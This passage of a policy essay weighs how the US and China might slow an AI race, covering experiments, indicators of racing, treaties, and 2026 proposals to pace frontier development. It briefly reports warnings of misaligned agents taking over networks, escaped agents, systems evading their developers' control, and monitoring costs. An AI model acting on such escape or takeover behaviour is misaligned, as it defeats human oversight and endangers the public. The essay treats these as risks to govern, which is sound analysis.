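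Unsafe choices added to the risk that the winner would suffer a setback and lose everything. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had chosen unsafe development half the time faced a 30% chance of this setback.

Neither of the researchers' preregistered predictions came true. Players facing a maximum risk of 90% were about as reckless as those facing 60%, and a separate test of players' appetite for risk did not predict their choices. The researchers then looked for other patterns and found that when two players were level and one had just played safe, that player's odds of switching to unsafe development were almost twice as high if the opponent had just made an unsafe choice.

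The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker than the evidence that players copied their opponents. Players who had been safe were more cautious when they were ahead, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. It disappeared among players who had just made an unsafe choice. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that the copying pattern, too, is only an association.

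All the players could see their opponent's choices, progress and accumulated risk, so the experiment did not test whether sharing information reduces racing. If people do copy their rivals, the effect of disclosure depends on what it reveals. A Chinese company may test more thoroughly after learning that an American rival did so, or skip a test after learning that the rival skipped it. Researchers could measure the effect of disclosure cheaply by repeating the experiment and hiding the opponent's choices from half the pairs. A setback in the experiment also harmed only the player who suffered it, whereas an AI disaster could harm both sides.

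To study the effects of fear, Abbink and colleagues designed a game about weapons and varied what players knew. Over 12 rounds, two players earned money and could spend one Australian dollar per round on a "rocket", which was useful only in a fight. The player with more rockets could pay to strike the other, who then lost all past earnings and 90% of future ones. If both had the same number of rockets, a strike ruined them both. Striking brought no profit, so players who cared only about money should never have bought a rocket.

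Some players could see how many rockets their opponent had and others could not. Hiding the numbers led to far fewer strikes but did not significantly reduce spending on rockets. The likely reason is that players who could see they were ahead knew a strike was safe, while those who couldn't see had to fear destroying themselves. When one player started with an advantage the other could never cancel, strikes increased sharply.

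This complicates the lesson from the race models, in which a wide, visible gap is calming, because those models don't let the leader attack. If an AI system could disable a rival's defences, a government might learn from an exact comparison of cyber capabilities that it could strike safely. Declaring which safety tests a laboratory runs carries much less of this danger. Trade between the players also led to fewer strikes, but didn't necessarily reduce spending on rockets. Similarly, studies of foreign investment found restraint in disputes but little evidence about racing.

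### Whether talking helps

Several experiments have found that communication reduces conflict, and one measured arming directly. Khan (2017), in *Essays in the Experimental Analysis of Conflict*, tested economists Sandeep Baliga and Tomas Sjöström's model of an arms race. In the model, a few players would arm whatever the other did. Slightly nervous players therefore arm as a precaution, which gives calmer players a reason to arm too, until everyone does. Baliga and Sjöström showed that talking can almost eliminate this danger if players who would arm regardless are rare enough, even though players can lie without penalty.

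In Khan's experiment, players who could exchange messages first were less likely to choose strategies that lead to an arms race, even where theory predicted that players without messages would always arm. Khan found no statistically significant effect when a third party tried to provoke conflict by recommending aggression.

*Communication and Conflict Management* (2015) found that most players in a repeated contest stopped spending on conflict when they could talk, and kept their restraint after the chance to talk had ended. The effect was weaker when the players could not divide the prize, so communication may do less to slow an AI race if both governments think the winner takes everything. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) found that, in a game between a rising and a declining power, communication and repeated dealings made the declining power less likely to start a preventive war.

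These results give some support to regular official talks. But the players decided for themselves, whereas a diplomat who makes a reassuring promise may have no influence over a company in California or Hangzhou. Spending in the games was also immediate and measurable, while a laboratory can keep a promise about testing time and still run poorer tests.

### What happened in simulated AI races

War games let players represent governments and companies and negotiate freely. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of the game *Intelligence Rising*, held between 2020 and 2024. Participants usually played in teams of two or three, as the American and Chinese governments and leading technology companies.

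Only a few games produced an agreement to slow development or build the most advanced AI jointly. In those games, the organisers secretly asked each team whether it would comply, and at least one team with substantial AI resources usually tried to cheat. Cheating was harder when the teams had put effort into verification. Companies often stressed safety when talking to governments but gave it low priority in their own research.

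Openness had mixed effects. When companies published all their research, they almost always began to race each other. But Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that building up conventional military power could be less destabilising than building up cyber power, perhaps because the other side could see the conventional build-up happening.

The games show how an agreement might fail but not how often. The organisers designed the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted early. They also ran the sessions and wrote the analysis, largely from memory, with written records for 17 of the 43 games. Many participants already worked on AI or worried about its risks. No group played the same game without information sharing or verification for comparison. A government could commission that comparison, with randomly assigned groups and neutral organisers, for far less than an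 inspection programme would cost.

### Four things to measure in AI

Past treaties and experiments leave much uncertain about whether such measures reduce racing, so the two governments should start collecting evidence before any AI arrangement begins. Four indicators would cover most of what racing means in practice. Some of the data for each is public, but no one can yet calculate any of them reliably for both countries.

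| Indicator | What is public | How a side could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing time before release | Release dates and scattered reports about testing | Run easy tests slowly, or use the model internally before testing it |
| Share of computing power spent on safety | Occasional promises | Relabel ordinary product work as safety |
| Releases brought forward after a rival's launch | Release dates, but rarely the planned dates | Plan for a late date, so that every release looks early |
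| Military AI spending | Some American budget figures and a Chinese defence total | Move projects into secret or civilian budgets |

Testing time is the most direct sign that a company is trading safety for speed. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to examine the company's newer models, compared with several months for GPT-4. Competition is one possible reason, but software has also automated many tests. Records should therefore include the hours of expert work and computing used in testing, as well as the number of days. The count of days should end when employees or agents first use the model for real work, because a dangerous system can do harm before customers see it.

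Computing power spent on safety is harder to define. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a team researching how to control very capable AI. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, and Fortune reported that month that the team had never received the promised computing power. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful, so a company could count that work as either safety research or product development. The two sides would need a fixed list of activities that qualify as safety work and an auditor to check samples.

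Records of safety work should include the total computing power used as well as its share of the company's computing power. If a company used 10 of its 100 units on safety last year and 30 of its 500 this year, the total tripled while the share fell from 10% to 6%. To protect commercial secrets, each company could publish both figures as an index that starts at 100.

The best evidence that a rival has made a company hurry is a release brought forward in response to the rival's launch. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said his company would bring some releases forward. Companies rarely admit this, and release dates alone can mislead. A company that releases six models a year at random times has about a 21% chance of releasing one within two weeks after a rival's launch. Over ten rival launches, chance alone would produce about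 two such releases, but it would be very unlikely to produce six.

A better method is for each company to give an auditor its planned release date when it finishes training a model. A company could name a later date than it expects to meet, but it would do so for every model. If its releases came 15 days early after a Chinese launch and 10 days early at other times, only the extra five days would suggest a reaction to China. The auditor should analyse launches by domestic competitors separately, since American companies may hurry more in response to each other than to Chinese companies.

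Military spending changes slowly, and the totals depend heavily on definitions. The Pentagon asked for about $1.8 billion for AI in its 2025 budget and about $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget, but the two categories don't cover the same things. China publishes no comparable figure, though researchers at Georgetown University estimated in 2021 from public contracts that its armed forces spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. A rise in total spending is a reason to look more closely but doesn't prove racing, because the money may be for defensive software or better logistics rather than autonomous weapons.

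### Deciding in advance what failure means

The two governments will find it harder to explain away a bad result if they publish the indicators, the period and the standard for failure in advance. The baseline should come from company records made before negotiations became public. Otherwise a company could cut its testing just before the measure starts and later present a return to normal as an improvement.

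If some companies join a measure before others, evaluators can compare the two groups, preferably with the order of joining drawn by lot. They can't compare the United States and China with similar countries, because there is only one such pair of rivals. Suppose testing time rises from 30 days to 42 at companies that have joined, and from 30 to 39 at companies that are still waiting. Evaluators can attribute about three of the 12 extra days to the measure, because the other nine would probably have come anyway. This estimate would be too low if the waiting companies had copied the new practice before joining.

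After two years, the following results would count as a failure to reduce racing:

- Testing at participating companies has grown no more than at the others, or has become shorter without becoming more thorough.
- The share of computing power spent on safety is lower than before the agreement.
- Companies bring releases forward after a foreign rival's launch by as many days as they did before.

Evaluators should also count risky new uses of AI, because longer testing may encourage a government to deploy it more widely. Faster growth in military AI spending would weaken a claim of success, but it should not settle the question alone, because definitions of that spending are loose.

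Two years may be too short to detect a modest benefit. Suppose there are 24 major releases a year, half of them from participating companies, and testing time typically varies by about 20 days from one release to the next. An evaluator would need about 16 months of data to have a good chance of detecting a 20-day increase in testing time, and more than five years for a 10-day increase. Over five years, automated testing and new kinds of models would probably change how much a day of testing accomplishes. The governments should therefore report how large an effect their data could have missed.

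A measure that does not reduce racing may still be worth keeping for another purpose. The two governments should judge a channel for reporting incidents by how quickly its warnings arrive and how often they are accurate, and should not close it just because laboratories are still racing. But if they adopted joint research or shareholdings mainly to slow the race, and companies raced as before, they would have good reason to end or redesign the arrangement.

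## Choosing between these measures and a ban

If inspections or shared research fail to slow a race, a government can try a different confidence-building measure or seek a ban on developing the systems it fears. Some campaigners would start with the ban. The choice depends on whether the harm would come from the systems themselves, which a hotline does not make safer, or from a misunderstanding between rivals, which they can clear up with less drastic measures than a ban.

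### A procedure for the choice

1. Name the harm. "AI risk" is too broad, but "a Chinese ministry mistakes an escaped American agent for an attack" is specific enough.
2. Ask whether the harm comes from misreading or from the technology. Imagine that both governments know everything about each other's systems and intentions. If the harm disappears, a CBM may be enough. If it remains, somebody has to build less, more slowly or differently.
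3. Ask whether the other side could see a breach in time. The time it takes to discover and answer a breach must be shorter than the time it takes the breach to do irreversible damage.
4. Ask what each side would give up, including income, medical advances, military options and any secrets that inspectors might learn.

Two simple games help with the second step. Babic and Wong (2026), in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race*, compare AI rivalry to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who trusts the others to stay has no reason to leave. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes American laboratories as caught in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing, whatever the others do.

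Whether confidence-building measures (CBMs) are enough depends on what each side expects to gain by racing alone. Suppose each side gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a side that holds back alone gets 0. Racing alone might be worth only 2, because the racer would probably lose control of its own system. Each side should then hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do so, and a CBM can provide that confidence. But if racing alone is worth 4, because the racer expects a lasting advantage, each side does better by racing even if it trusts the other to hold back. The two sides then need a limit with checks and penalties. Evidence about the danger can change what governments expect to gain by racing alone, and therefore which approach they need.

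### Applying it to three cases

| | Cyber incident mistaken for an attack | Loss of control over a frontier system | Military dominance by one side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the harm | Mostly misreading | The technology | The shift in power |
| Could a rival see a breach in time? | A warning needs little checking | Only for very large training runs | For large weapons, rarely for software |
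| Main sacrifice | Some disclosure | More capable models, and perhaps the lead | Military options |
| First choice | Incident channel | Ceiling on development | Limits on particular uses |

A ban on developing AI agents would prevent the cyber incident, but both countries would lose a technology they use throughout their economies. An incident channel would require a much smaller sacrifice. The break-in itself is a separate harm that does come from the technology. After the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned run on hold, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company estimates that its new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Either government could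 require such precautions at home without the other's consent.

Better information would not remove the danger of losing control of AI. Two governments could know all about each other's laboratories and still each conclude that its own engineers were careful enough. In September 2026, Amodei warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that within six to twelve months a swarm of misaligned agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers. A cap on AI development would address this danger directly, but only if each side could detect a breach before the forbidden system was running.

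When the harm is military dominance, accurate information may confirm a government's worst fear or, as in the rocket experiment of Abbink and colleagues, show the stronger side that it can attack safely. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 was a limit that suited this harm. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to build nationwide missile defences, which might have allowed one of them to strike first and survive the retaliation. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the treaty. The radar was unfinished, and a national defence would have taken many more years to build, so Washington had time to protest. Moscow admitted the violation in 1989.

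Software for attacking a rival's networks gives no such notice. Werbach (2025) adds in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* that many dangerous uses of AI, such as finding unknown software flaws, have military or intelligence value that neither country is likely to give up. A general ban on AI cyber weapons therefore fails the third and fourth steps. Rules on particular uses, such as the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, have better prospects.

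### The case for banning superintelligence

In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signers, who include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. They would lift it only once scientists broadly agree that superintelligence can be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports doing so. The statement does not specify who would judge whether scientists agree, or how anyone would measure public support in China.

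Supporters of this ban see the main problem as control, not misunderstanding. They argue that nobody knows how to control a system far more capable than people, so both countries could lose everything whichever one builds it. Rivals with excellent information could still race to disaster if each believed its own laboratory could control such a system. The race models give this argument some support when the two sides know they are level.

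In November 2025 Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit, published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. A coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and monitor those above 10^22. It would also forbid research that brought superintelligence closer or made the agreement harder to verify. Owners would have to declare any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. People could keep using existing AI applications. Scher and his colleagues acknowledged that the political will for such an agreement did not yet exist.

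The limit on clusters is low because larger clusters would reach 10^24 operations much sooner. At full speed, 16 H100 chips would need almost two years, and a hundred would need less than four months. The next table applies the same calculation to higher ceilings, using the evidence on hidden data centres from Koopmanschap and Barten.

| Ban on training runs above | Chips needed to exceed it in about four months | Could outsiders find the site? |
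|---|---|---|
| 10^24 operations | 100 | No, it fits in a shipping container |
| 10^26 operations | 10,000 | Mostly, if nobody is hiding it |
| 10^27 operations | 100,000 | Probably, although a government might hide it with difficulty |

A high ceiling on training compute is easier to check but permits more powerful models. It also becomes less effective over time. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms were cutting the computing power language models need for a given level of performance roughly threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^27 operations to train today would take 10^26 in about two years. Negotiators would have to keep lowering the ceiling, and each reduction would make violations easier to hide.

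Scher and colleagues would rely on tracking chips. That should work well for new chips, which come from few factories, but less well for the roughly one million existing chips that outsiders would struggle to trace. A ban at 10^24 operations would therefore also depend on informants and intelligence gathering.

### Why others prefer less than a ban

Opponents of a ban on development argue that AI is too useful to stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls a halt or pause infeasible and undesirable. He expects great benefits, particularly in medicine, believes developers can build AI safely, and does not want authoritarian states to build it first. A halt would also cost his company a great deal of money.

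MacCarthy considers the costs of a different ban, which would stop rival powers from using each other's models. Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor all use Chinese models and would have to replace them. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, these companies could keep their current tools, and the loss would be future medicines, discoveries and products that arrived late or never. That loss could be much larger, but nobody can estimate it well.

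Verification is the other obstacle. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, write that the science of checking AI commitments is at an early stage and that it is not yet clear what is technically possible. Supporters of a ban accept much of this and conclude that governments should urgently build verification tools, while supporters of confidence-building measures conclude that governments should begin with promises they can already check.

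The two camps also fear different mistakes. A government that bans development too early loses benefits but can usually lift the ban, whereas one that waits too long may not get a second chance. This favours caution if both sides obey the ban, but less so if one side cheats, because the other may be unable to recover its lost position.

### Keeping a lead through chip controls

Supporters of American export controls want to limit China while leaving American developers free. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and the tools to make them the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, argued that DeepSeek's success with fewer resources had made the controls more important.

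People who hold this view think openness helps the rival. In September 2026 US agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens, or small pieces of text, from American models (The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*). Bessent told Congress that "distill" was a polite word for "steal", and that it was very important to keep advanced chips from other countries, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. They also think a longer lead makes the United States safer, because its laboratories can take precautions without being overtaken.

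The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* makes the opposite case. It puts the cost of disruption to the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars and notes that China retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals. If Beijing came to believe that American companies were close to a decisive system built on Taiwanese chips, it might move against Taiwan. The essay also argues that the controls rule out a global safety regime.

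The record since then supports neither side fully. In October 2025 China had roughly a fifth as much computing power as America, but its best released models have stayed three to eight months behind the frontier. The controls have probably limited its best model less than they have limited how many people it can serve with AI and how many experiments it can run. American policy has also wavered. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China in return for a 25% fee, as Babic and Wong recount. The claim that controls rule out cooperation was too strong, since the two governments agreed on an incident channel in September 2026 while many controls remained in force, though they have not agreed to limit development.

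### The 2026 proposals to slow the frontier

In 2026 American developers began to ask for a limit on the speed of AI development, which would restrict more than a confidence-building measure but less than a ban. On 4 June Anthropic published a report on AI systems that help build their successors (Council on Foreign Relations, *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*). A week later OpenAI called for an international organisation that could coordinate action, "including slowing frontier development when needed" (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*).

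By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to create the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development (Fortune, 2026). The blogger thezvi pointed out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they wanted the means to slow down later and were not yet requesting a slowdown. In September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). OpenAI had released a more powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, days before.

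Amodei's September essay set out three steps:

- Companies give outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, as some bank supervisors have. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments.
- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

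He said pacing would not halt training. In November he proposed putting several of these ideas into American law, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors without people. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that pacing is needed (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*).

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects to letting the industry police itself and notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. The plan also has no agreed way to measure pace. Leicht asks whether "paced" development would mean a capability threshold, a limit on computing power or a rule on how companies divide their resources. Competition law might prevent companies from settling that question among themselves.

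Slowing down would shrink the United States' lead, but perhaps by less than it seems. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that a US slowdown would also slow China, because American companies' models would be less capable. *Agreements Have a Clock* estimates that the leader's ideas account for 81% of the progress of a follower six months behind. If that contribution shrinks in proportion to the gap, a leader that halved its speed would still have about half its lead after a year. If the follower could keep up its full speed without the leader's ideas, the lead would disappear in that year.

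### How Washington and Beijing answered

Neither government accepted the idea. On 8 September Bessent said the United States could not pause because China would not. Six days later Trump called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax". Mint reported that China's foreign ministry responded to the calls for a slowdown by condemning "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". The state-backed *Global Times* accused Amodei of trying to preserve American dominance.

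Amodei's essay asked for mutual restraint but, as Stan (2026) noted in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, it also urged Washington to sell China no powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment. This gave Beijing an easy reason to refuse. Singer nevertheless thinks Beijing could change its position if Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risks in their own models.

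In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, saw an opening for talks in a post by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. The post set two conditions. Negotiators had to separate genuine security threats from ordinary technological competition, and any American rules had to bind American companies equally. The Center argued that the United States had mostly met the second condition because it had restricted its own companies' models more than Chinese ones. An Illinois law will also require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028.

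The Center recommended that the September talks produce five results: an emergency channel, a definition of a genuine security threat, a working group on pacing, a commitment to publish research on alignment and control, and a joint presidential statement on loss of control. The governments agreed on the channel, but their published summit texts contain no definition of a threat and no promise to discuss pacing. At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

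Bessent's explanation is consistent with either game. If he would accept a slowdown once he was confident that China would join, better information could help. If he would refuse even then, the obstacle is the advantage of winning the race. American officials could ask Beijing what it would do, and unofficial talks would be an easy way to start.

### Whether modest measures prepare the way for limits

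Many supporters of CBMs hope that small agreements will make larger ones possible. History offers examples on both sides.

| Early measure | What followed |
|---|---|
| Soviet and American scientists measure explosions at each other's nuclear test sites, 1988 | New verification rules in 1990 bring a 1974 limit on underground tests into force |
| Argentine and Brazilian leaders visit each other's enrichment plants, 1987–88 | A joint ban on nuclear explosives, with inspections, in 1991 |
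| The superpowers agree to exchange data on chemical weapons and visit sites, 1989 | A global ban in 1993 |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | No treaty limiting the size of surface fleets |
| India and Pakistan exchange lists of nuclear sites from 1992 and announce missile tests from 2005 | No limits, and both arsenals grow |
| The United States and Russia set up a cyber hotline, 2013 | No limits on cyber weapons |

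Nuclear testing is the clearest case. The two governments signed the 1974 treaty, which capped underground explosions at 150 kilotons, but the United States did not ratify it for sixteen years because of doubts about verification. The joint measurements helped settle one technical dispute. In all three successful cases, the early measure gave officials experience with visits, data or instruments that a limit would later require. The naval agreement and the two sets of warnings helped the sides avoid accidents but did not improve their ability to count or inspect weapons.

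Political change is another possible explanation. Gorbachev wanted limits, and Argentina and Brazil had new civilian governments, whereas India and Pakistan remained hostile. These six cases were also selected, so the proportion of successes can't show how often CBMs lead to limits. The cases suggest that a CBM can remove a technical obstacle once leaders want a limit, but they give little reason to think that a CBM makes leaders want one.

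Unofficial talks on AI fit this pattern. By early 2024 American and Chinese experts had agreed that humans must make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Biden and Xi adopted the same principle that November. The experts may have made the wording easier to accept, but neither leader had to give up an existing weapon or accept inspections.

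A government that wants the option of a ceiling on AI development should choose confidence-building measures that give both sides practice in enforcing one, such as counting chips and testing power meters together. A channel for communicating about incidents would not provide that practice on its own.

### Whether modest measures relieve the pressure for limits

Supporters of a ban fear that a hotline will let leaders claim to have dealt with AI. Some experimental evidence from climate policy supports the concern. In 2019 David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein reported six experiments in which people supported a carbon tax less when researchers also offered them a mild alternative, enrolling households in green energy by default. The effect disappeared when participants learned how little the alternative would achieve. The experiments concerned domestic policy, and rival governments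 may not behave like survey participants.

The nuclear test ban of 1963 is the best historical example. Public alarm about radioactive fallout had helped push the superpowers to negotiate. They banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but could not agree on inspections for underground tests. Public concern about nuclear weapons faded once the fallout stopped. The historian Paul Boyer counted the treaty among several causes, along with the Vietnam War. The United States carried out about two-thirds of its more than 1,000 tests after signing. Governments did not conclude a complete ban until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

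The 1963 treaty was a partial ban, and a CBM might remove even less of the public's fear. A complete ban was not available that year, so the partial one may have reduced pressure for a complete ban without displacing a better agreement. But other evidence suggests that weaker measures need not end efforts to secure stronger ones. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated over inspections for years after adopting yearly declarations. Amodei, who welcomed both the incident channel and the White House accord, later proposed binding speed limits in November.

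Modest measures can make officials more willing to accept a limit on AI development while weakening public demand for one. Governments could reduce the second effect by stating plainly, when they announce a channel for reporting AI incidents, that it doesn't restrict anyone's development of AI.

### Combinations, and when to change course

The United States and China have tried combining a hotline with a narrow prohibition. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for commercial gain, or knowingly support such theft. They also agreed to set up a hotline and hold regular meetings between ministers. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by Chinese groups had fallen sharply, but the decline had begun in mid-2014, before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking its promise.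 Investigators could often detect an intrusion, but had more trouble proving that it served a company rather than an intelligence agency.

An AI ban should therefore depend on something observable. The two governments could promise that no AI agent will enter the other's nuclear command or hospital systems, whatever its purpose, and use the incident channel to report and investigate violations. Spies might object to including command systems, but a rule that covers both accidental and deliberate entry would mean the government whose systems were entered doesn't have to guess the motive.

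Two other combinations address different parts of the loss-of-control problem. The first is a high ceiling on training runs, perhaps 10^27 operations, with declared chip numbers and trial inspections. It would slow the largest projects but miss small ones. The second is MacCarthy's proposal for common safety tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons and loss of human control. Every model, including open Chinese ones, would have to pass before release, and American hosting services would refuse those that failed. Both countries could keep trading in models that passed. However, the tests would not cover a dangerous system that a laboratory uses only internally.

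Some policies work against each other. For example, tighter chip controls may preserve an American lead, but they reduce the benefit China can expect from restraint. If Washington wanted a ceiling on AI development in both countries, it could offer to relax particular controls as China accepted inspections, and restore them if China broke the agreement.

Several developments should move a government from CBMs towards a limit on development:

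- Warnings arrive promptly and both sides believe them, yet the incidents become more harmful.
- Evaluators in both countries independently find that the same kind of system evades its developers' control.
- Developers cannot stop or contain a system within the time their own safety rules allow.
- Trial inspections detect a simulated breach early enough for the other side to respond.

The first three show that the harm comes from the technology, and the fourth shows that a limit could work. If the danger grows before inspections are ready, a government can still restrict its own laboratories while it negotiates, since it may lose less of its lead than officials assume.

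A government should move back towards CBMs if the ceiling is no longer a good measure of danger, for example because small training runs that nobody can detect produce the forbidden capabilities. It should also reconsider if repeated accusations of cheating cannot be resolved and both sides start to prepare secret projects. Evidence that developers can control more powerful systems would justify raising the ceiling gradually. The agreement should name the people who will assess that evidence from the start, because later each government will know which conclusion favours its own laboratories.
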